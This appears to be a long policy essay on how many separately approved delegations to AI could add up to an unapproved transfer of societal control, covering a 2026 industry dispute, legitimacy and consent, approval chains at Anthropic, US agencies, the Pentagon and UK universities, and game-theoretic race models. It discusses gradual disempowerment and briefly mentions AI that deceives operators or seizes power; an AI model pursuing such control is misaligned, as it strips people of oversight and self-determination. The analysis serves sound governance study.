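# Separately approved delegations to AI and the question of collective consent

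## What would it mean for a handover to AI to be approved in parts but never as a whole?

People in the AI industry now use "handover" to mean a transfer of control over society's direction from people to AI systems. Control can move in small pieces as well as in the single event that discussions often picture, such as a machine seizing power or a government putting one in charge. For example, a hospital lets an AI system assign beds, a tax office lets one pick whom to audit, and an air force lets one rank targets, each with the approval of someone authorized to give it. After enough of these steps, AI systems might make most of the decisions that matter without anyone having agreed to that. Political philosophers have long debated questions like whether such separate approvals add up to agreement to the whole, and whether it matters if they don't. The issue came up in a public dispute between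 AI companies in November 2026.

### The dispute of November 2026

On 25 November the news site Axios ran a story about Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, some employees there had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, AI far more capable than any person. She wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others reason that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than people can, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Proponents cite self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive far less if statistics show the cars are safer.

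Mills also reviewed Amodei's past remarks area by area. Amodei had said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first, and that AI systems could come to lead research projects and give humans orders. In a 2024 essay, he sketched one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. He had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even where they make worse decisions than AI, and a company spokesperson told Axios that he has often argued for human control.

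Amodei replied on X the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will to AI. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he said no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He compared this to the old argument over autocracy, where faster decisions don't justify giving up self-rule. His main complaint was that the story had blurred the distinction between AI governing society and AI completing a particular task from beginning to end. He opposes AI government, but his view on tasks is mixed. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he thinks more autonomy is often clearly desirable, and will save many lives, in tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. He would consider slowing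 or stopping some other uses, for instance to limit job disruption or to keep AI from developing more powerful AI on its own.

Axios stood by its story, and outside observers were divided. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the reply consistent with Amodei's public record and called the Axios framing uncharitable, since anyone who runs a coding agent has already handed some decisions to an AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is fair to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from blunter statements by other Anthropic leaders.

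Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said on 18 November that giving AI control would be a "terrible idea" and that it could happen by accident or by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for "deliberate choices" about what kind of world to build. Altman added that OpenAI would rather give up on superintelligence than reach it by a route that "surrenders humanity's control over its own future", as quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026).

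The phrase "silent consensus" comes from Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who was writing for himself and not for the company. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) adapts a lecture he gave at Harvard in October, where he claimed that the industry has largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He said people accept it because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree that it is good. The Harvard Crimson gives a fuller account in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball despises this consensus and thinks its adherents have overestimated how fast AI would displace people. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo describes meeting someone who seems to share it. This person, who is building AI at one of the big labs, says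 that rule by a benevolent AI is "not my preferred outcome" but sees no other option once superintelligence exists.

EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026) reports that Altman, Amodei and Meta's AI chief Alexandr Wang all say they want people to keep authority over society's future. They differ on whether people could give up that authority or become unable to exercise it.

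### Approving each task and rejecting the sum

Amodei's distinction is a sensible one. Somebody can want an AI to design a cancer drug and not want an AI to run the health ministry. The trouble is that governing a society consists, to a large extent, of tasks: ranking patients, granting permits, setting budgets, deciding where the police patrol. A person who judges these one at a time may approve most of them. The distinction gives no guidance on what to say once AI systems perform nearly all of them. Read this way, Mills and Amodei could both be right about his views. She listed the areas in which he might let AI decide, and he objected to the total. (Distributing a society's economic resources looks like governing even when it stands alone on the list, so the line between the two isn't sharp to begin with.)

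In an imaginary county, the hospital's board lets an AI system set the order in which patients have surgery, because the system made fewer mistakes than staff in trials. The county's only bank lets another system decide on loans, and the housing office lets a third allocate public flats. Each organisation has the right to do this, tests its system carefully and gets the better decisions it hoped for.

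A resident might support each of the three proposals and still object, without contradicting herself, that no person in her county now decides who gets treatment, credit or a home. Suppose she values each change at 2 points for the better decisions it brings, but subtracts 10 if people no longer make any of the three decisions. Then one change is worth 2 to her and two are worth 4, but all three are worth 6 − 10 = −4. Each organisation looks only at its own activity and sees a gain of 2, so none of them considers the loss of 10. The numbers are arbitrary, and a neighbour who doesn't mind people making none of these decisions would have no such objection. The example shows only that supporting every part doesn't commit anyone to supporting the whole.

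Each of the county's three changes is a *delegation*, in which an organisation or person with the authority to make certain decisions lets an AI system make them or carry them out. A *local approval* is permission for one delegation, given by whoever has authority over that activity. The *combined outcome* is the division of control between people and AI that results from all the delegations together. In the county, AI decides on surgery, credit and housing.

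A *collective body* is an institution entitled to decide for a whole group, such as a legislature, an electorate or a treaty conference. *Consent* is agreement that makes it permissible to do something that would otherwise wrong the person who agrees, as when a patient agrees to surgery. *Collective consent* is agreement to the combined outcome, given by or for everyone through a procedure entitled to bind them. A handover approved in parts but never as a whole is one like the county's, which has three local approvals but no collective consent.

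Some people in the debate mean a different sort of handover. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who imagines building a godlike AI, becoming satisfied that it shares human aims, and then asking it to arrange the world as it sees fit. That plan includes a moment when somebody could put the question to the public, which the county never had.

No AI system in the county disobeyed anyone, either. Much AI safety research concerns systems that deceive their operators or grab power, and Anthropic's spokesperson was addressing that worry when telling Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Even if such training succeeded completely, the county would look the same. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) likewise presents a hypothesis in which people lose influence without any coordinated power-seeking by AI.

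The problem can arise even when the systems work well. In an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), the law professor Thomas A. Smith considers advice that is reliably better than the decision-maker's own judgement. Deferring to such advice is often rational. But some institutions require people to justify their decisions only when they depart from the machine's recommendation, and Smith argues that years of deference under such a rule may weaken the abilities that meaningful human control depends on. The dependence then comes from "a sequence of decisions each of which was sound", so nobody need have been careless. Smith is concerned more with decision-makers' judgement than with the public's consent, so his argument covers only part of the county's problem.

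### Rightful, lawful and beneficial

An outcome has *legitimacy* when those who decided it had the right to decide it. This is different from legality. A junta's decrees may be lawful under rules the junta wrote, but its subjects can still deny that it has any right to rule them. People can also accept an outcome as legitimate when its legality is doubtful. The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, allowed amendments only if every state legislature agreed, but the framers of 1787 had their new constitution take effect once conventions in nine of the thirteen states ratified it. This was irregular at best under the old rules, yet few Americans now think the result illegitimate.

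Legitimacy also differs from good results. A thief who invests your savings well still had no right to take them, and an elected parliament has the right to pass a budget even if it is a foolish one. Amodei's line about efficiency and security depends on this difference, because nobody could sacrifice legitimacy for efficiency if the two were the same thing. But instrumentalists in political philosophy tie legitimacy more closely to results, holding that a procedure's authority comes from the results it tends to produce. Even they judge the procedure over many decisions, so they don't consider every lucky outcome legitimate.

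A defender of the county's arrangements can't settle the matter by pointing out that everything was legal or that patients and borrowers are better off, even if both are true. The lack of a vote on the combined outcome doesn't settle it for a critic either, because the two sides disagree about whether that outcome needed its own vote.

### Three meanings of "nobody chose it"

People who object to such a handover tend to say that nobody chose it. They may mean that it was *unintended* (no one was aiming at it), *undecided* (no one with authority over the whole made a decision about it), or *unwanted* (most people would have rejected it if asked). Ordinary politics has examples of each occurring without the other two.

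When a general election leaves no party with a majority, hardly any voter was aiming for that result, and the ballot paper didn't offer it. The result is unintended, but the electorate still decided it through the procedure that entitles it to decide, and most people may be quite content with the coalition that follows.

American time zones are the opposite case. The railways deliberately introduced them on 18 November 1883, and most large towns had set their clocks to match within a year or so. Congress didn't put the zones into law until 1918. For those thirty-five years, most people accepted standard time even though no body with authority over the whole country had decided on it.

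The end of hanging in Britain was unwanted, but it was intended and authorized. Parliament suspended the death penalty for murder in 1965 and made the change permanent in 1969, though polls at the time showed that most of the public wanted to keep the penalty.

Few people today regard any of these three outcomes as a usurpation, which suggests that none of the three meanings is enough by itself to show that something wrongful happened, and that a good deal depends on which one a speaker has in mind. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely answered Amodei, "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance." Lovely first claims that the outcome is undecided, which can be checked against what legislatures and electorates have done. He then claims that it is unwanted, which is a prediction about how people would vote and needs evidence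 about opinion. He does not think it is unintended, since on his account Amodei, perhaps more than anyone else, made the choice for everybody.

Altman's two routes divide along the same lines. A handover by accident is unintended, while a handover by design is intended but can still be undecided if a company is behind it. His call for deliberate choices would deal with the accident, but it leaves open who chooses, and a firm that chooses deliberately on behalf of humanity still lacks humanity's consent. Ball's silent consensus is harder to classify. If everyone in a laboratory expects a handover and no one there prefers it, they could bring it about through their daily work without intending it.

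Ball has also given a reason to doubt that being "undecided" counts much against a handover. In an earlier essay, which the Alexander Hamilton Institute quotes, he argued that the world has no single mind, so there is no "we" who "decides" where a technology should go, though he didn't conclude that people have no say. If he is right, nearly every large change in history was undecided in this sense, and a critic who objects to a handover because it was undecided has to explain why it needed a decision when so many other changes happened without one.

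## Who approves reliance on AI today, and what does each approval cover?

Organisations create records when they start to rely on AI, because someone has to buy the software, sign the risk assessment or write the policy. Records from Anthropic, the US government's civilian agencies and the Pentagon show how much each approval covers and whether anyone had to approve the combined reliance on AI.

### Anthropic's use of Claude

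A private company generally needs no outside permission to let its engineers use an AI system. At Anthropic, the owners delegate authority to the board, which delegates it to managers and staff. The company sold shares to the public in November 2026, but *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that seven founders keep 50.1% of the vote, so the new shareholders can't outvote them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the share prospectus that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely. With the employees' support, the founders can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake who are supposed to hold the company to its mission. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires its directors to weigh the interests of the people it affects as well as those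 of shareholders, although the people it affects have no vote.

Claude's role at Anthropic has grown quickly. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and found that AI was radically changing the work of software developers. By June 2026 Claude was writing 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder put the share at over 90%. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that the prospectus also attributes more than 90% of September's code contributions to Claude.

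The amount of code Claude writes is a poor measure of control, because an engineer can make every design decision and leave Claude only the typing. A better measure is the share of work Claude leads. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). That estimate is for August, and the figure for February was below 1%. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so AI is helping to measure how much of the work AI has taken over. Anthropic also published three measurements of the pace of AI development alongside the estimate (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

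An internal experiment at Anthropic gives some idea of what leading involves. It compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Researchers spend much of their day making choices like these. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, The Next Web reports.

Anthropic sets its own tests for widening Claude's role, and it can extend or end the arrangement when it likes. Its August 2026 risk report also examines internal use as a whole, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company found that AI had significantly sped up its research, but it did not yet believe that the pace had doubled. Amodei's reply to Axios allowed for limits on AI that builds its own successors, but The Straits Times points out that he didn't say where the line should be. People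 at Anthropic therefore do watch Claude's internal work as a whole, but they do so on the company's behalf, and faster AI development affects a great many people who have no say in the company's choices.

### US civilian agencies

The federal government documents its approvals more formally. On 3 April 2025 Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (the White House budget office), issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on how agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it. He acted for the president, under statutes in which Congress had asked for such guidance. Another memorandum, from December 2025, covers the political neutrality of the language models that agencies buy.

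M-25-21 doesn't approve any particular system. Each large agency appoints a chief AI officer and a governance board, and its officials then approve uses within the agency's own remit. An everyday use such as summarising documents needs little more than that. Stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI, which means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before relying on such a system, the agency has to:

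- test it under conditions close to those of real use;
- write an impact assessment that covers its purpose, its data and its likely effects;
- have someone who didn't develop the system review that assessment, and get a signature from the person who accepts the risk.

Afterwards, staff must monitor the system, someone must be able to intervene, and people it harms must have a way to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies a year to make existing high-impact systems comply or stop using them. Approvals have no standard expiry date. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement for one system, for instance if meeting it would seriously obstruct critical work, but must reconsider the waiver every year.

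The public has a limited part in these approvals. Agencies are supposed to seek feedback from users and the public where appropriate, but someone who claims a benefit can't choose whether AI assesses the claim. The Biden administration's earlier memorandum required agencies to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them and, where practicable, to let them opt out in favour of a human. M-25-21 dropped both requirements.

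These approvals rest on an earlier delegation, from Congress to the agencies. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) describes the limits that US law puts on that delegation. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be extremely explicit when it hands over a question of major importance. Agencies must also let the public comment on proposed rules. Caputo draws on these limits to suggest which AI governance decisions people might leave to AI systems and which they should keep. It isn't clear that the limits would apply to a large number of small delegations to AI, since each one changes only how an agency does a job that Congress has already given it.

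US federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, which is the closest thing to a total. The one released in December 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses at 37 agencies, and the agencies judged that 227 of those uses could affect rights or safety. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that listed uses at eleven agencies nearly doubled in a year, from 571 to 1,110. Their uses of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) rose from 32 to 282.

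These numbers count entries rather than decisions, so a chatbot for forty staff and a system that screens a million claims each count once. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to contribute to the inventory. Still, anyone can read it and object to what is in it, which is more than most companies offer. But nobody has the job of approving the list as a whole.

### The Pentagon

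In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy for making the US military an "AI-first" force. He judged moving too slowly a bigger danger than imperfectly aligned AI. The strategy set up seven projects, including a network of AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes, and a project that gives the department's roughly three million personnel access to commercial AI models. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also created a board that can waive internal rules that slow things down, but it can't waive statutes.

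Autonomous weapons come under a separate document, Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed in January 2023. It defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. For most such weapons, three senior officials must approve development before it begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve the weapon before the forces can use it. The officials check that testing was realistic, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't mean that a person approves each shot.

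Some weapons, such as supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles, need no senior review. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. An approval can cover later variants of the same weapon unless their algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings differ substantially.

The directive covers weapons, but much of the military's AI is software that advises people. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes command systems from defence contractors that automatically assign tasks to drones and propose "kill chains", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. If an officer still chooses the target and orders the strike, the software isn't an autonomous weapon under the directive, so the senior officials don't have to review it as one. But an officer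 who accepts nearly every proposal has handed a good part of the choice to the software, and nobody at the top of the department would need to have approved that rate of acceptance.

### The three chains compared

| | Anthropic | US civilian agencies | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Company leaders and managers | Budget director sets the rules; agency officials approve uses | Defense secretary for the strategy; senior officials for most autonomous weapons |
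| On whose behalf | The company, with a public-benefit duty | The president and Congress, and through them voters | The president as commander-in-chief, and through him voters |
| Activity | The company's engineering and research | Each agency's existing duties | Military operations, intelligence and administration |
| Test | The company's own measures of usefulness and risk | Testing and an impact assessment for high-impact uses | Speed of adoption for the strategy; testing, legality and human judgement for weapons |
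| Duration | Until the company changes its mind | No standard expiry, but continued monitoring and yearly review of waivers | No standard expiry; new review of a weapon after substantial change |
| Affected without being asked | Users, competitors and anyone whom faster AI development affects | People who claim benefits, apply for permits or face enforcement | Soldiers, and civilians in war zones, most of whom can't vote in the US |
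| Duty to consider the sum | Some review of total internal use, by the company itself | A yearly list, with no approval of the total | A strategy for the whole department, but no test of how much control people keep |

Some institutions do look beyond the system in front of them, despite what the last row may suggest. Agency governance boards are supposed to coordinate AI across the whole agency. Congress has asked the Pentagon to report yearly, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Fujimoto and Benz also report that in 2025 the Government Accountability Office recommended a framework to guide investment and measure progress in the Pentagon's joint command network, which is meant to connect the military services and speed up commanders' decisions with AI. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks the world should have the option to slow or pause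 frontier AI development so that "societal structures" can keep up. Legislatures and international bodies have also taken up AI as a whole.

Most of these wider reviews are about safety, cost, legality or speed. An agency could do well on all four while its staff made fewer and fewer of its decisions. None of the three chains requires anyone to ask whether the resulting division of control between people and AI is acceptable within one organisation, let alone across all of them.

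### British universities and the research assessment

One study of British universities covers many separate adoptions of AI at once, which is rare. Every several years, expert panels grade the universities' research in the Research Excellence Framework, or REF. The results steer around £2 billion of public money a year, according to REF 2029's *Guidance on Submissions* (2025). Preparing a submission is expensive, and the 2021 round cost about £471 million, or some £3 million for each institution, according to the University of Bristol's *Report reveals potential of AI to help UK Higher Education sector*. A university therefore has a reason to try a tool that saves work, and another if it suspects that its rivals have already tried one.

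Research England, which manages the REF, commissioned the study *REF-AI. Exploring the potential of generative AI for REF2029* (2025). Richard Watermeyer of Bristol led it, and his team visited 16 institutions across the four nations of the UK between June and September 2025. The study included focus groups with over 200 senior academics and professional staff, 32 interviews with university leaders and REF managers, and an online survey that drew about 400 responses, according to the Academy of Social Sciences' *Has generative AI already transformed research assessment*.

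The team found that universities widely used generative AI to prepare their submissions, but in very different ways. Some used it to gather evidence of their research's impact and draft the accompanying case studies. Others had built their own tools, or used AI to review and score their research before deciding what to submit. Richer universities with in-house experts could do more, and poorer ones worried about falling behind. Staff also expected colleagues to keep using AI in secret if a university discouraged it.

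Between 54% and 75% of survey respondents strongly opposed using generative AI, depending on the part of the process. The most popular use, help with impact case studies, was supported by 23%. Times Higher Education's *Most academics strongly opposed to using AI in REF 2029* (2025) adds that senior staff were generally more favourable, so the people with authority to approve AI tended to like it more than those who would have to work with it. Adoption went ahead in some places despite strong objections among the staff the team reached, but sixteen visits and a voluntary survey are not enough to establish what share of all universities rely on AI or what a typical academic thinks.

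Universities have since written their own rules, which differ. The London School of Economics' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in REF Preparations* allows AI to identify eligible publications and produce first drafts of case studies. The University of Liverpool's *Assessment, REF and KEF preparation* allows AI to be used for editorial help and modelling submissions, but not for decisions about research quality or what to submit. UK CORI's *Review and Analysis of UK Institutional Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) found that, of 44 institutions, only 27% offered staff AI guidance specific to research, and only one had a fully integrated strategy, policy and guidance for generative AI in research.

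*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) treats the case as an example of a general failure, with "no body positioned to oversee the pattern" that the separate adoptions produced. It argues that public authorities need continuous monitoring to catch what no single decision reveals. Tom Crick co-wrote it and also worked on the REF study, so it is not an independent reading of that study. The REF study called for national oversight, including a governance framework for AI in the REF and perhaps a shared AI platform open to every university.

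"No body" is a little too strong, because the REF has a director, a programme board and a steering group. UKRI's *Use of generative AI in application preparation and assessment* quotes the director promising to develop a policy on generative AI with the assessment panels. So a body with relevant authority existed, even if nobody had tasked it with tracking how universities used AI among themselves. The contents list of the final guidance, which REF 2029 updated in November 2026, has no heading for generative AI, although rules on it could appear under other headings or in the separate panel criteria.

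The REF team may also use AI. In a summer 2026 survey on the last open points of policy, it told respondents that it might summarise their answers with Microsoft's Copilot assistant, after removing names, and that "Copilot is not used to make decisions". REF 2029's *Research Excellence Framework 2029 survey on final policy developments* (2026) also says that decisions would draw on a summary of the responses rather than individual ones. If Copilot helps to write that summary, it has some influence over which arguments the decision-makers see. This use is modest and openly declared, and a human summariser would have the same influence, but it shows how hard it is to have AI help with a decision without playing any part in making it.

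### AI that arrives in an update

All the approvals so far began with someone choosing to use AI, but sometimes nobody makes that choice. Suppose a housing office buys software to track applications, and the supplier later adds an AI feature that sorts them by urgency and switches it on for every customer. Staff find the new order sensible and start each morning at the top of the list. The office approved the software, and its contract allowed updates, but nobody there decided that AI should determine whose application gets attention first.

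Suppliers add AI to products that organisations already use. In January 2025, for example, Google began including its Gemini assistant, previously a paid extra, in standard business subscriptions to Workspace, its email and document service. Administrators can often turn such features off. Delegation begins only when people rely on the output, which may happen one employee at a time and without any record. Reliance can also go unrecorded when employees bring in their own AI tools, as some university staff expected their colleagues to do.

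An organisation can close part of the gap by contract. M-25-22 directs US agencies to seek terms that require suppliers to notify them before adding new AI features to a system already in service, which gives an official a chance to test or refuse the feature. But the memorandum doesn't apply to a "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it, such as a word processor or a map navigation system. This exemption is practical, since few agencies could review every change to a spelling checker. It is harder to justify now that a word processor may summarise a case file and draft the decision letter, because the agency might have no approval on record for either use.

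## How can approved decisions add up to a result that nobody approved?

Even if organisations had complete records showing that a named person approved each use of AI, the combined outcome could still be one that none of those people wanted. Economists and voting theorists have described several ways this can happen, mostly without AI in mind, and a remedy for one often fails for another.

### The railway to Ithaca

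In the 1950s a passenger railway served Ithaca, New York. The trains were slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could, but only the railway ran reliably in all weather. The line didn't earn enough to continue, and the company closed it in May 1959. *A Closed Road* (Futility Closet, 2016) recounts that the closure dismayed commuters, whose own decisions to travel by other means had left the line with too few passengers.

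Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University in Ithaca, based his 1966 article "The Tyranny of Small Decisions" on the episode. Travellers decided about one journey at a time, and no single choice to drive could have put the railway at risk. The company used ticket sales to decide whether to run trains at all, and nobody asked the travellers whether the line should close. Ticket sales reflected what individual journeys were worth to travellers, but not the value of having a train available when the roads ice over.

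Kahn's test was to ask each resident how much they would pledge every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service. If the pledges exceeded what people had been spending on fares, the market had failed to reflect the service's full value to them. Closing the line would still have been right unless the pledges also covered the cost of the trains. Kahn was confident that the pledges would have exceeded fares, but his evidence was what he himself would have paid. A real appeal for pledges would also have tempted people to let their neighbours pay.

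The same thing could happen to a person whose job AI can do. Say the county's bank keeps one loan officer, at a cost of 60,000 a year, for customers who don't want software to judge them. Two thousand customers would each pay 50 a year to know she is available, or 100,000 in total. But the bank charges only for appointments, at 30 each, and 500 bookings bring in 15,000, so it cuts the post. The customers who took the quicker automated route chose sensibly each time, and the managers had every right to cut the job. Together, their decisions removed something worth more to the customers than it cost. A yearly fee for access to the officer would have saved her job, so in this case it's enough for someone to ask whether customers want to keep the officer at all.

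In 1982 the ecologist William Odum applied Kahn's idea to the coastal marshes of Connecticut and Massachusetts, almost half of which disappeared between 1950 and 1970. Landowners and officials converted hundreds of small tracts, one decision at a time. Nobody planned the total loss, and the public might well have backed preservation if anyone had asked.

### Ten firms with a shared cost

Kahn's travellers didn't foresee the closure, but people can also produce a bad result that they do foresee. Suppose each of ten firms can delegate some work to AI. A firm gains 3 by delegating, but every firm loses 1 for each delegation, including its own. Delegating therefore leaves a firm 3 − 1 = 2 better off than holding back, whatever the other nine do. So all ten delegate, and each ends up with 3 − 10 = −7, when each would have had 0 if they had all held back. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's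 dilemma*, in which each player has a choice that is better for them whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off when they all make it than when nobody does.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives an economic reason why costs might spread like this. Workers who lose their jobs to AI have less to spend, so all the firms lose sales. In the simplest version of the model, a firm compares what it saves by automating a task with its own share of the lost sales. The ten-firm game is a case of this model in which the saving is 3, the lost sales total 10, and each firm bears a tenth of them.

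More competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would bear the whole loss of 10, so it would leave the work to people. With three firms, each would bear 3.33, which is still more than the saving. If a fourth firm joins the market, each firm's share drops to 2.5, which is below the saving, and all four automate.

An agreement among the firms doesn't help much either. Suppose four of the ten agree not to automate while the other six go ahead. The four end at −6 each, a little better than the −7 they would get if all ten automated. But a firm that quietly leaves the agreement gets 3 − 7 = −4, so each member has a reason to leave. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that retraining and giving workers shares in the profits would shrink the problem, while a basic income or a tax on profits wouldn't change a firm's incentive to automate. In their model, the solution is a tax on each automated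 task equal to the harm it does to the other firms. That tax would be 9 here, although any tax above 2 would stop the ten firms from automating.

Their result depends on displaced workers ending up with less income. If most of them moved into better-paid jobs, each firm's automation would raise everyone's sales, and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this less likely, because workers displaced in the past have tended to suffer large and lasting losses.

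The model deals only with money, so applying it to a loss of human control requires assuming that this loss spreads in the same way. If it does, the county may be in a harder position than the ten firms. The resident who minded that no person decided on surgery, credit or housing bore that loss, while the hospital, the bank and the housing office did not. This is a *third-party effect*, a consequence for people who aren't party to an agreement. The ten firms would all sign a binding pact if someone could enforce it, but the county's three organisations would have no reason of their own to want one.

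### When trust would be enough

A small change in the payoffs produces a very different game. Suppose each firm gets 4 if they all hold back, 2 if it delegates, and nothing if it holds back while the others delegate.

| | The other nine hold back | The other nine delegate |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared-cost game:** hold back | 0 | −9 |
| **Shared-cost game:** delegate | 2 | −7 |
| **Stag hunt:** hold back | 4 | 0 |
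| **Stag hunt:** delegate | 2 | 2 |

In the *stag hunt*, named after a parable of Rousseau's, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare. Likewise, a firm does best by holding back from delegating to AI if it trusts the others to hold back, and by delegating if it doesn't. It is stable for all the firms to hold back or for all of them to delegate, so to reach the better outcome they need assurance that the others will hold back too, rather than a tax or a penalty.

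Firms can still find it hard to be confident that the others will hold back. If a single defection spoils the joint restraint, a firm should hold back only when it thinks there is a better than even chance that all nine others will. Suppose it considers each of them 90% reliable, independently of the rest. The chance that all nine hold back is then only about 39%, so the cautious choice is to delegate.

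In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argue that the race to build more capable AI is a stag hunt. They think the racers would gain more by slowing down together than by getting briefly ahead in a race that could end in disaster even for the winner. They describe two such races, one inside the other. American companies compete among themselves, and those companies cite the race with China as the reason not to accept binding rules. Landemore and Tang say the racers lack a way to verify restraint and a witness whom all sides believe, and they would have a citizens' assembly serve as that witness. Their argument is about the speed of development, but it bears on delegation because companies speed up partly by giving research work to AI.

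Their argument came shortly after the leaders of several AI companies endorsed a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. That pressure fits a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma equally well, because a player who holds back alone loses in both games.

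### Is the AI race really a stag hunt?

Whether competing firms race to develop AI depends mainly on how dangerous they think racing is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at its own steady speed. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern in which neither firm would gain by changing its own behavior. If the risk is moderate, racing and pacing (keeping roughly level with safety) are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. If the risk is high, pacing is the only equilibrium.

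Suppose profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race, and by 5% when both hold to the pace of safety research. Racing together is then more profitable unless it carries a risk of disaster of more than about 5% a year. Below that level the firms are not in a stag hunt, because they prefer racing together to pacing together. But they count only their own profits, so a race that suits them could still be far too dangerous for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms took some of society's losses into account.

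*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a game with a similar pattern, and it also contains a true prisoner's dilemma. Two developers who both work safely get 59 each. One who is unsafe against a safe rival gets 121.6, and two unsafe developers get 68 each, but in both cases only if they escape disaster. A safe developer facing an unsafe one gets 5.4. Those payoffs imply four ranges:

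| Risk of disaster for an unsafe developer | Stable outcome | What kind of situation it is |
|---|---|---|
| Below 13% | Both unsafe | Both prefer the race |
| 13% to 52% | Both unsafe | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 52% to 92% | Both safe or both unsafe | Stag hunt |
| Above 92% | Both safe | No race |

These percentages follow from invented prizes and aren't estimates of the real danger. Disaster in this game also strikes only the developer who took the risk, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model it strikes both. The order of the ranges matters more than their exact boundaries. As the feared risk rises, the same two developers can move from wanting a race, to being trapped in one, to needing only each other's trust to avoid one.

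For states, the disagreement is largely about what governments value. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. It assumes that each state cares about its capability relative to its rival's and sees defeat as a more immediate danger than misaligned AI, so a state that pauses alone loses by definition. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that states put survival first. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing for it risks war and loss of control, so mutual restraint is better for both sides.

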